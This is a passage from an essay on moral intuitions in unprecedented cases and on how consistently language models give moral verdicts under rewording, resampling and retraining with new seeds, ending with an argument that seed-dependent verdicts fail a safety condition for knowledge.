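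Alexander argues that happiness is like this too. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. A child learns "happy" and "sad" from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't determine whether happiness consists of satisfaction or positive emotion. If the child later has to compare a satisfied Finn with a cheerful Costa Rican, she will probably have an opinion about which one is happier, and Alexander suggests that random variation in her starting point may have determined it.

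Alexander thinks people with different moral theories also agree on ordinary cases. Utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. So do religious moralists and people who think morality consists of rules. But if people with unlimited power reshaped the world to fit their theories, the results would be very different. Followers of one theory might fill the universe with creatures in drugged bliss, which followers of another would consider an abomination. Alexander therefore doubts that the comparison with strength captures how far moral theories diverge, since a person with the strongest grip at least has fairly strong arms. He prefers to compare the theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of a city.

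His own intuitions also conflict. They tell him to follow all the lines at once, so any outcome that fits one theory perfectly and violates another seems repugnant to him. This is a problem for people who, like him, think that ethics depends on our conception of morality. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of that conception can say that one of the lines is correct, but would still need a way to find out which.

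The argument explains how people could share nearly all their everyday verdicts without sharing a moral theory, but it explains less well where disagreement begins. People already disagree about abortion and capital punishment, which are hardly remote from ordinary life. The dispute between a genetic mother and a birth mother doesn't involve extreme amounts of anything, either. A vast increase in power is one way to separate features that usually occur together, but they can also separate within a single household.

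### Can we trust intuitions about new cases?

People often have an immediate sense of what is right in a situation they have never met before. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) cites research suggesting that the emotional system is "a flexible learning system" that constantly updates its evaluations to guide decisions, and he argues against the view that such intuitions are automatic, inflexible reactions. If that research is right, an intuition may draw on a lifetime of experience that the person cannot put into words.

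In his later work, Railton supports this view with polls of his ethics students about trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts in a way that kills one other person. He also asked the students how their trust in a roommate would change if they learned that the roommate had acted.

| Case | How the one person dies | Students in favor of acting | Most common effect on trust |
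|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | You divert the trolley onto a track where one person is working | About 80% | No change |
| Wave | You wave the five off the track, and a bystander who also follows the signal steps onto it | 70% to 90% | No change |
| Footbridge | You push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | About 25% | Less trust |
| Beckon | You beckon to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it | About 35% | Less trust |

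Most students rejected Beckon as well as Footbridge, even though Beckon involves no physical force against anyone. A popular explanation of the Footbridge result, that people recoil from using such force, therefore doesn't cover Beckon. Railton suggests that the students were imagining what kind of person would do such a thing. The polls fit his view that intuition involves a complex model of other people, though he stresses that they were not controlled experiments and are only suggestive.

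Railton thinks artificial systems could acquire a similar competence. Networks that learn from large amounts of data can already handle new sentences and images without a list of rules, and he expects a comparable body of learned common sense could support judgments about new moral cases.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, replies that even a sophisticated learner needs good data, meaning examples that represent the cases it will later judge, and good training, meaning feedback that reflects the right values. He illustrates the problem with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, if experimenters feed the rat until it is full and return it to the cage, it keeps pressing the lever but leaves the food uneaten, because past rewards have attached a positive value to pressing itself, regardless of the outcome.

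Greene thinks something similar happens in Footbridge. Pushing people off bridges almost always has terrible results, so we have learned to find it horrifying. But the case stipulates that pushing will have the best possible result. Our intuitions, in his words, have been "trained up in one maze and then tested in another".

Railton's explanation of the polls doesn't remove this difficulty. In everyday life, people who are willing to kill a bystander are usually dangerous, so a judgment about their character is also a good guide to whether their actions are right. In Footbridge, the killing saves more lives than it takes, so the two judgments can differ. The students may be right to trust the roommate less and still be wrong about what the roommate should have done.

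Greene says that he and Railton have no fundamental disagreement, and quotes Railton's warning that intuitions can be only as informative as the experience behind them. Both discuss a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, using several forms of birth control. Most people condemn this but struggle to say why. Railton says the couple were risking their relationship, so the intuition may reflect a real danger. Greene accepts that our experience may be a good guide to that danger, but says it may be unrepresentative when it comes to inherited disease, because birth control separates sex from conception. The same intuition can therefore rest on good evidence about one feature of a case and outdated evidence about another.

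Railton found that intuitions about new technology can change quickly. When he first asked students whether a self-driving car should hit a wall and kill its occupant to save five pedestrians, 35% said yes. Within several years, 65% did. He suggests that students stopped thinking of the car as a person and started thinking about general rules. The polls cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in public opinion, and they don't show whether the earlier or the later majority was right.

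For unfamiliar problems, Greene recommends explicit reasoning about which action will best achieve a goal. He argues that this favors consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make actions right or wrong. Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject, on empirical grounds, his account of the psychology behind moral judgment. Greene's warning about unrepresentative experience doesn't depend on that account, because it applies to any learner. His remedy is more contentious. If we reason about the agreed fight with the sole goal of preventing harm, we assume that consent has no weight of its own, which is the very point in question.

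### Which problems are unfamiliar?

To follow Greene's advice, we have to know when a problem is unfamiliar. *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, quotes his 2014 definition of unfamiliar problems as ones with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". He argues that reliable instincts about such problems would be a miracle, because fast judgments draw only on genes, culture and personal experience.

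According to the notes, this is hard to apply. Humans presumably saw few cartoons during their evolution, yet people who have never seen one can follow the movements immediately, because the principles behind their fast judgments about objects also work on drawings. We would need to know how moral intuition works before we could say which moral problems it can't handle.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, goes further and argues that we should abandon the concept because there is no principled way to separate familiar problems from new ones. Every problem has some familiar parts, and every decision is new in some way. Familiarity also varies from person to person. Climate change might be familiar to the daughter of climate scientists and new to her friend.

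Dale considers whether a problem could be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way, as the first car did. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, from the same teaching notes, applies this idea to Footbridge. Most people have experienced betrayal and situations with no good option, so every part of the case may be familiar. But to show that the whole case is familiar, we would also have to show that the combination adds nothing new. In the two-weight model, consent and harm are both familiar, and the trouble comes entirely from their combination.

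Greene suggests using disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, because if two informed people have conflicting intuitions, at least one intuition must be wrong. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too. Agreement isn't a reliable sign of familiarity either. People in many cultures give similar answers to Footbridge, which Greene considers a clear example of an unfamiliar problem. They could agree because they learned the same associations from ordinary violence, just as networks can agree because they share a bias.

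We can avoid some of these difficulties by defining "unprecedented" in terms of rules instead of experience. A case is unprecedented, relative to a set of earlier verdicts, if plausible rules that fit those verdicts give different verdicts on it. We then don't have to measure how strange the case feels or how much conscious effort it takes. The same case can be unprecedented for one person and not for another, because their earlier verdicts differ. But we do have to say which rules are plausible.

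### Rules that fit every precedent

The need for that restriction is an old philosophical problem. Nelson Goodman gave a famous example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green. Now define "grue" to mean green if first examined before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits two rules that make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

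Saul Kripke found a similar problem in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions, so the skeptic asks what makes 125 the correct way to continue.

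We can invent moral rules of this kind too. "Swindling is wrong until 2030 and permissible afterward" fits every verdict on swindling so far. If we had to take such rules seriously, every future case would be unprecedented, including the phone call to the grandmother.

An obvious reply is that we should prefer simpler rules. Addition seems simpler than quaddition, and a rule without an expiry date seems simpler than a rule with one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) considers the same reply for Transformers, whose designers can build in a bias toward the intended rule. The paper also explains that Transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this shows only that someone could program one to add, not that it would learn addition from examples.

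Goodman objected that simplicity depends on which words we treat as basic. To people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the complicated term, because its definition would mention a date. He proposed that we instead prefer terms with a longer record of use in predictions. Either standard excludes artificial rules like the one about 2030, but neither gives us a reason to prefer "only consent matters" over "only harm matters", since the two are about equally simple and both use words that people have relied on for centuries.

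Kripke's solution appeals to shared practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours. Similarly, a pupil who answered 5 to 68 + 57 would be wrong because other people would correct the answer. This applies even if the pupil has never tried that sum, since the community already has a settled way of adding.

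Shared practice also settles the case of the imitated voice, because people who condemn other swindles will correct anyone who excuses this one. It helps much less when a genetic mother and a birth mother first claim the same child. People who have always agreed about who counts as a mother may now disagree, and each can say that they are applying the concept as before. Courts and families may eventually agree on how to decide such cases, but that agreement cannot guide the first verdict.

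## How stable are language models' moral verdicts?

Someone who asks a language model about an unprecedented case can't look up whether its verdict is right, but they can check how easily the verdict changes. Researchers can ask the same model again, reword the question, ask a different model, or retrain the model with a new seed. Asking again measures the randomness in how a model chooses its words, and rewording shows whether the verdict depends on details that should not matter. Asking a different model changes the data, the design and the developer at once. Only retraining on the same data shows whether the same training could have produced a different verdict, and it is by far the most expensive check.

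Studies of language models' moral judgments rarely retrain the models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about selected scenarios.

### The same conflict told in different ways

Much of the evidence on how repeating or rewording a question affects models' moral verdicts comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 classified each conflict as the fault of the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or as needing more information.

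Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence. Two retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's slang. The other six added a remark meant to influence the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". For a smaller sample, the researchers also changed the instructions, for example by asking for an explanation before the verdict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

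| Model | Any difference among three identical requests | Small edits | New point of view | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 |

Small edits to a post probably change some verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the flips after such edits to ordinary variation between samples, because the average flip rate of 7.5% is below the 8.3% of cases in which three identical requests did not all agree. But three requests have more chances to differ than the single new verdict on an edited post, which the researchers compared with the most common verdict of the three. With only two possible verdicts, ordinary variation should make that single comparison differ one-third to two-thirds as often, or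 about 3% to 6% of the time.

The change in point of view had a much larger effect. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since people tend to leave things out when they describe their own quarrels, and a reader might trust a neutral account more. The new versions also replaced the forum's slang with a question about fault, so point of view may not explain the whole difference.

Changing the instructions changed more than a fifth of the verdicts on average, even though it added no information about the conflict. When the researchers gave no instructions and had another model sort the free-form replies into verdicts, 55% differed from the original ones. Some of that difference comes from the sorting, since two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed only 66% of the time. The smaller sample used to test the instructions contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts,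 whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the comparison with small edits exaggerates the effect of the instructions.

### Which verdicts flip

A model's own inconsistency partly predicts which verdicts will change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 unaltered posts and measured how spread out they were:

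normalized entropy = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, which is five, and pₖ is the share of samples that gave verdict k. The entropy is 0 if all the verdicts are the same and 1 if they are evenly spread across the five options. A ten-to-five split between two verdicts gives about 0.4. At that level, a rewritten post had a 35% to 55% chance of getting a different verdict, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 25% when the entropy was close to zero.

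The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so entropy explained between 5% and 24% of the variation in flips. The paper's abstract gives higher correlations, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower ones are safer because the researchers calculated them with separate samples for the entropy and the original verdict. If a user asks five times and gets the same answer, that is some evidence that the verdict is firm, but the model can still change it when the story is told in the third person.

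Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped about half the time, compared with 9% of those that blamed the other party. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her choice of caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. The new ending doesn't change what he did, though it might reveal something about his attitude.

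Longer reasoning did not remove the instability. Four models designed to reason before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. They explicitly checked their conclusions mainly on difficult posts. When a model checked its conclusion under all three sets of instructions, its three verdicts matched 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never checked. Harder posts probably lead to both checking and instability, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

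### When rewording changes the question

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models on two trolley problems, Switch and Footbridge. In Switch, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time when the prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" When the prompt described the situation or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o answered "yes" at least 99% of the time.

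GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to the first prompt in 69% of cases, so the change in its answers was not a complete reversal. The wording affected whether it gave a verdict more than which verdict it gave. GPT-4o-mini almost never said that someone should push the man in Footbridge, but said 92% of the time that pushing him was permissible. Those answers are compatible, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

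GPT-4o-mini's answers also show that a model can give the same answer consistently without giving the same verdict. It always answered "yes" to the Switch question, except when "No" was listed before "Yes", where it answered "yes" 88% of the time. It even answered "yes" when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped, which reversed its verdict.

Outside researchers may be unable to keep the model fixed. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the first prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although OpenAI reported the same model version throughout. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software that runs the model or filters its answers.

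Other changes in wording should clearly make no moral difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a well-known scenario in which a model can trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 70B made the trade in 0% of trials with some company names and 88.7% with others. Three other models, including GPT-5, never traded in 27,000 trials. They may reject insider trading in general, or may have learned to recognize this published test. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about trolley problems, which may prompt models to repeat familiar summaries instead of working out a judgment.

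Telling a model which moral theory to apply does not make its answers consistent either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists (who judge acts by moral rules) or virtue ethicists (who ask what a person of good character would do). They translated the answers into logical statements and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs they compared. Each model gave only three answers per scenario under each theory, so the percentages are based on few comparisons. The questions also raised slightly different issues, which could justify some of the differences between the answers.

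### Agreement between models

Pairs of models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of unaltered posts. Models look more alike in studies that average over many cases. For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o. Each dilemma offered six actions, one for each value that some psychologists consider a foundation of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families all chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity.

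Models with similar totals can still give different verdicts on individual dilemmas. If two models each choose the caring action in 60 of 100 dilemmas, there may be as few as 20 in which both choose it. GPT-4o's answers also depended on the question format. It rarely picked the action based on sanctity from a list, but endorsed it fairly often when no alternatives were given. These answers may be consistent, because someone can approve of an action and still prefer another.

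The similarity also depends on the test. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement with statements from a psychological scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One set of statements was about making personal sacrifices to help strangers, and the other was about harming some people to save more. The researchers asked for each answer ten times under six forms of instruction. The answers were consistent enough to interpret in 25 of 30 measurements, although the researchers chose the cutoff for consistency by eye.

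Most models rejected harming people for the greater good more firmly than human participants did. Nine of the 11 models with usable results scored significantly below the human average of 3.3. The models agreed less about helping strangers. Ten of 14 scored significantly above the human average of 3.65, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored significantly below it. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models from different developers differed systematically in how they weighted moral values.

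Models may agree more about which considerations matter than about how much each one matters. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, then compared their lists with ones philosophers had written for the same cases. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, so either the task is easy or the model that judged the matches was lenient. Two systems can both list consent and harm and still reach opposite verdicts about a consensual fight, as the two runs of the simple moral learner did.

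### Where people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. To reduce the chance that models had memorized the discussions, they rewrote the posts and kept only those that a model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many judgments as there were human ones, then calculated

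gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points. Models matched people well when at least 90% of the commenters agreed, but the gap grew to about 34 points for GPT models when commenters were almost evenly split.

The measure itself produces part of this pattern. Suppose a model always gives the majority's verdict. If 95% of commenters share that verdict, the gap is 5 points, but if 55% share it, the gap is 45 points. A large gap on a divisive case therefore shows that the model is more one-sided than the commenters, but the model may still be right and may still agree with the majority. On the most divisive cases, models often gave a single verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

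Combining the models restored only a little of the human variety, reducing the average gap from 25 points to 22. The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all value mentions, compared with 35% for the ten most common in people's explanations. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of mentions in the models' explanations and 5.5% in people's. A user who takes a model's firm verdict to mean that the question is settled could therefore be misled about cases that divide people.

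### Retraining with a new seed

No one appears to have published an experiment that retrains a language model with several seeds and compares the resulting models' verdicts on individual moral cases. Repeatedly sampling one model can't show how much verdicts vary between seeds. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the Reddit posts, but those verdicts all came from one set of weights. The same model trained with another seed might have given different verdicts just as consistently.

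The closest experiment used survey questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on political opinions. Across 11 sets of training data, the share of answers typical of Democrats rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the rest were typical of Republicans. The study used three seeds for each combination of model, training method and data set. It then measured how often the model's answers matched Democratic opinion, counting only answers that matched one party's opinion or the other's.

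The typical standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and method. In all three sets of runs, a majority opinion in the data usually became a larger majority in the model's answers. The data therefore largely determined the model's political leaning, while the seed modestly affected its strength.

We can infer little from this result about unprecedented moral cases. The score is an average, so it can hide disagreement between runs about individual questions. The seed comparison also used only questions whose content the training data had covered in different words. The researchers left out their second set of questions, on topics absent from training, where we would expect seeds to matter more.

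*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* provides further indirect evidence. Its cognitive-bias scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned models, which suggests that runs from the same pretrained network vary around a shared pattern. It doesn't show how much that pattern would change with a new pretraining seed, which mattered more than the fine-tuning seed for reward models and for refusals of harmful requests. The case for seed-dependent moral verdicts is therefore a plausible inference from other tasks, and nobody knows how many verdicts would change.

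### More consistent but no more accurate

If inconsistency is a fault, developers could try to train it away. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that this can succeed without improving a model's moral judgment. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had confirmed that each dilemma, as formally described, contained two duties that no single action could fulfill. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from each of five ethical perspectives. It then compared its answers in pairs, and training rewarded those it judged better argued.

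The researchers tested the model on cases from other sources, before and after training. They also gave the untrained model four example answers in its prompt, chosen to show the desired behavior. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
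| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | Not tested |

Training halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options. Hedged or indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of replies. But the model still supported both sides of the same quarrel almost as often as before, depending on which one was speaking. If one party was to blame, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, and the researchers can detect the error without knowing which party it was. Accuracy on fables fell by about three points.

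A model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose each question has two options, one of which is right. If a model changes its verdict when the options swap places, exactly one of its two answers is wrong, so its error rate, averaged over both orders, must be at least half its flip rate. Reducing flips from 14.3% to 6.6% lowers this minimum from about 7% to 3%, but the actual error rate could be much higher, since even a model that always picks the wrong option never flips.

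Adding four examples to the prompt made verdicts even more consistent and reduced siding with the narrator, but the model accepted the user's framing far more often. It also declared 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the examples. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

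Of these tests, only the fable test has an answer key, and it measures whether a model can identify a story's lesson, not whether it can judge if the lesson is true. The researchers also trained each version of the model only once, so their margins of error reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between seeds, which could easily account for a three-point change in accuracy. However, two runs with altered training methods also produced steadier verdicts without better judgment, which makes an unlucky seed a less likely explanation.

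### Training on an ethical framework

An and Du (2026) report a more encouraging result in *MoralReason*. They trained a model to follow a chosen ethical theory, and it often did so in scenarios that were not in its training data. They used the same collection of 680 ambiguous scenarios, each offering two actions, on which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured flips. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du used its choices as the answer key.

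An and Du kept the 171 scenarios on which the three theories did not all agree, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model for each theory. The reward was 3 points for choosing the action that fit the theory and up to 2 more for using words associated with it. The test prompt did not name a theory.

| Theory used in training | Score before | Best score during training |
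|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

A score of 0.964 does not mean that 96% of the verdicts were utilitarian. An and Du first calculated a raw score s for each theory, roughly the share of the model's choices that fit it. They then converted the three raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

score for theory f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ), summed over all three theories g

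A small τ exaggerates the differences. With τ = 0.1, a model whose choices fit virtue ethics 60% of the time and each of the other theories 50% of the time would score about 0.58 for virtue ethics and 0.21 for each of the others. The actual model had almost the same scores before training, so its apparently strong preference for virtue ethics could reflect a difference of about five scenarios in 50. The published figures also use the best test result from any point in training, which favors points where a model scored well by chance. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

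The test measures agreement with Claude's version of each theory, which is open to dispute. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the utilitarian answer in Claude's answer key is to kill him. Many utilitarians would object that armies that spare the wounded produce better results in the long run.

A simpler rule might also explain some of the success. The first action listed was the deontological choice in 74.7% of scenarios and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%. If those shares hold for all 680 scenarios, the gap must come from the quarter on which the theories disagree. In at least about 65% of that quarter, the first action must have been the deontological choice and the second the utilitarian one. A model that had only learned to prefer the second action, or to prefer acting to refusing, could therefore look fairly utilitarian.

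The test scenarios that An and Du call out-of-distribution were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training scenarios and passed through the same filter. An and Du themselves criticize *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), which used games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because its training and test scenarios were too similar to prove that the model had generalized.

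The filter makes the test easier in another way. The three theories disagreed on every training scenario, so the rewards indicated which theory to follow in exactly the cases where the choice mattered. This is like adding the example (1, −1) to the two-weight model's training data, which removes the ambiguity for every seed. A harder test would use cases that separate two versions of the same theory. For example, when the number of people is fixed, the action that maximizes total well-being also maximizes average well-being. The two goals can conflict when the choice affects how many people will exist, and a model trained only on cases with a fixed population would have no evidence about whether to maximize the total or the average.

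## What do the results imply about moral knowledge?

A person can reach a true verdict without knowing that it is true. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock that shows noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good reasons for her belief, but if she had looked a few minutes sooner, she would have been wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, several philosophers hold that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong about it, a condition they call safety. Safety is a modal condition, meaning it concerns what could have happened as well as what did.

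Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, call a belief about some question safe if the method that produced it could not easily have led to a false belief about that question. An example from Robert Nozick shows why the method matters. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well and concludes that he is. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking would not have misled her.

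### Two arguments

The seed experiments suggest an argument that some true moral verdicts are not knowledge. It can be called the luck argument:

1. The training cases fit several moral rules equally well.
2. These rules give different verdicts on some unprecedented case.
3. The seed decides which rule a run learns, and therefore which verdict it gives.
4. The developer could easily have used another seed.
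5. So even if the verdict is true, the same method could easily have given a false one.
6. A belief based on the verdict is therefore unsafe, and if knowledge requires safety, it is not knowledge.

When retraining always gives the same verdict, the luck argument does not apply. The agreement argument covers these cases:

1. Every run gives the same verdict on some unprecedented case.
2. The runs share data, architecture or starting weights, which would make them agree whether or not the verdict was true.
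3. Agreement is evidence for a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is true than when it is false.
4. So the agreement shows that the verdict is stable under retraining, but not that the method is reliable on such cases.

Neither argument implies that a verdict is false, and neither affects most everyday verdicts. For example, under every plausible rule, a criminal who imitates a grandson's voice to get money acts wrongly, so the second premise of the luck argument is false in that case.

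The arguments also apply if networks have no beliefs, because the belief in question can be that of a user who asks whether two adults may agree to a bare-knuckle fight and accepts the answer. In the two-weight model, one run classified the fight as permissible and another classified it as impermissible. If the fight is permissible, a user of the first run has a true belief, but would have had a false one if the developer had happened to use the other seed.

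Philosophers disagree about how much risk of error a safe belief can carry. Timothy Williamson's version of safety allows no errors in any close possibility, while Duncan Pritchard's allows a few in possibilities that are close but not very close. This distinction is hard to apply to seeds, because numerically closer seeds don't have more similar effects on training. If every seed is a very close possibility, one divergent run in 512 makes a verdict unsafe on both versions. If every seed is close but not very close, Pritchard's version could allow one such run, but not an even split.

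### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. The usual reason, which Clarke-Doane and Baras give, is that two acts alike in every nonmoral respect cannot differ morally.

This is a problem for a simpler definition, on which a belief is safe if we could not easily have held that same belief when it was false. *Global Safety* gives the example of Paige, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and gets 156, not knowing that the calculator is broken and gives random answers. Her belief is safe on the simpler definition because 12 × 13 could not have been anything other than 156. The definition would also count a network's moral verdicts as safe if its training run happened to learn the correct moral rule.

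The usual solution is to consider the other answers a method could have given. Paige's calculator could easily have shown 146, and she would have believed it. Clarke-Doane and Baras also consider the method's answers to similar questions. Suppose someone's rules for working out tips are generally bad but happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. Their belief about that bill is unsafe because the rules would have given wrong answers for similar bills.

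Under this wider definition, a necessary moral truth could not have changed, so safety depends on whether the method could easily have given other verdicts. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane uses this point to defend human moral knowledge. Some critics argue that evolution would have given us our basic moral beliefs whether or not they were true. Clarke-Doane replies that if we were bound to have these beliefs, we could not easily have had different ones. The moral truths could not have been different either, so the beliefs are safe if true.

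The luck argument withstands this defense because its premise is that the verdict could easily have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras themselves give a similar example, a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. Someone who learns that a belief came from this pill has good reason to doubt that the belief is safe. A seed that determines which of two moral rules a network learns has much the same effect.

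Philosophers have not agreed on the exact definition of safety. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's wider version still fails for necessary truths, and that adding a requirement that the believer have a relevant ability doesn't help. But the luck argument needs only the principle that a method is unsafe if it could easily have given the opposite answer to the same question.

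### Is a new seed a new method?

A defender of the network could object that training with another seed would have been a different method. Two examples in *Global Safety* support opposite answers to this objection. In one, a man reads the time from the world's most reliable clock, which could easily have been malfunctioning that day but was not. Pritchard says the man's belief is safe because what matters is what happens when he consults the working clock. In the other, Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box and gets a correct reading of his temperature. Unknown to him, every other thermometer in the box is broken. *Global Safety* argues that Tom does not know his temperature, and that Pritchard's treatment of the clock would wrongly imply that he does.

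A trained network can resemble either the clock or the thermometer, depending on how we describe the method.

| Description of the method | Could it easily have given the opposite verdict? |
|---|---|
| Ask this network, with its present weights | No, if its answers do not vary |
| Train a network in this way with any seed, then ask it | Yes, if the seeds split |
| Train any common type of network on these data, then ask it | Yes, if the seeds split or a common design favors another rule |

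Clarke-Doane and Baras admit there is no settled way to choose between such descriptions. A critic can always find one that makes a belief unsafe, and a defender can find one that makes it safe if true.

The thermometer seems the better comparison. Tom had no reason to pick the one that worked, and developers usually have no reason to think that one seed will lead to a better moral rule than another. They can't find out from held-out tests either. If a developer trained many networks and kept one because it had learned the correct rule, the choice would no longer be a matter of luck, but the developer would have to know which rule was correct.

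We can also ask whether to trust a verdict without deciding whether it is safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine you learn that a mad scientist rolled a six, and would have put your brain in a vat if the die had landed on any other number. This gives you no reason to doubt that you have hands, although you narrowly escaped being wrong. They use the case to illustrate the view that evidence of a narrow escape matters only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is true. A user of the network has such a reason, because nothing shows whether this training run is one that produced a correct verdict.

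Probability makes this more precise. When a network says that the fight is permissible, the user should update as follows:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of this answer if the fight is permissible)/(chance of this answer if it is not)

Suppose 60% of seeds lead to "permissible", and nothing in the training makes the true verdict more likely than the false one. The chance of hearing "permissible" is then 60% whichever verdict is true. The ratio of these two chances is 1, so the user should be no more confident after hearing the answer than before. The same holds for any share of seeds from 50%, where the runs disagree most, to 100%, where they are unanimous.

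Both arguments therefore depend on the assumption that training does not favor the true verdict on the case in question. If that assumption is right, the dispute over methods affects whether a lucky verdict counts as knowledge, but makes little difference to whether anyone should rely on that verdict.

### Can reasoning settle what training left open?

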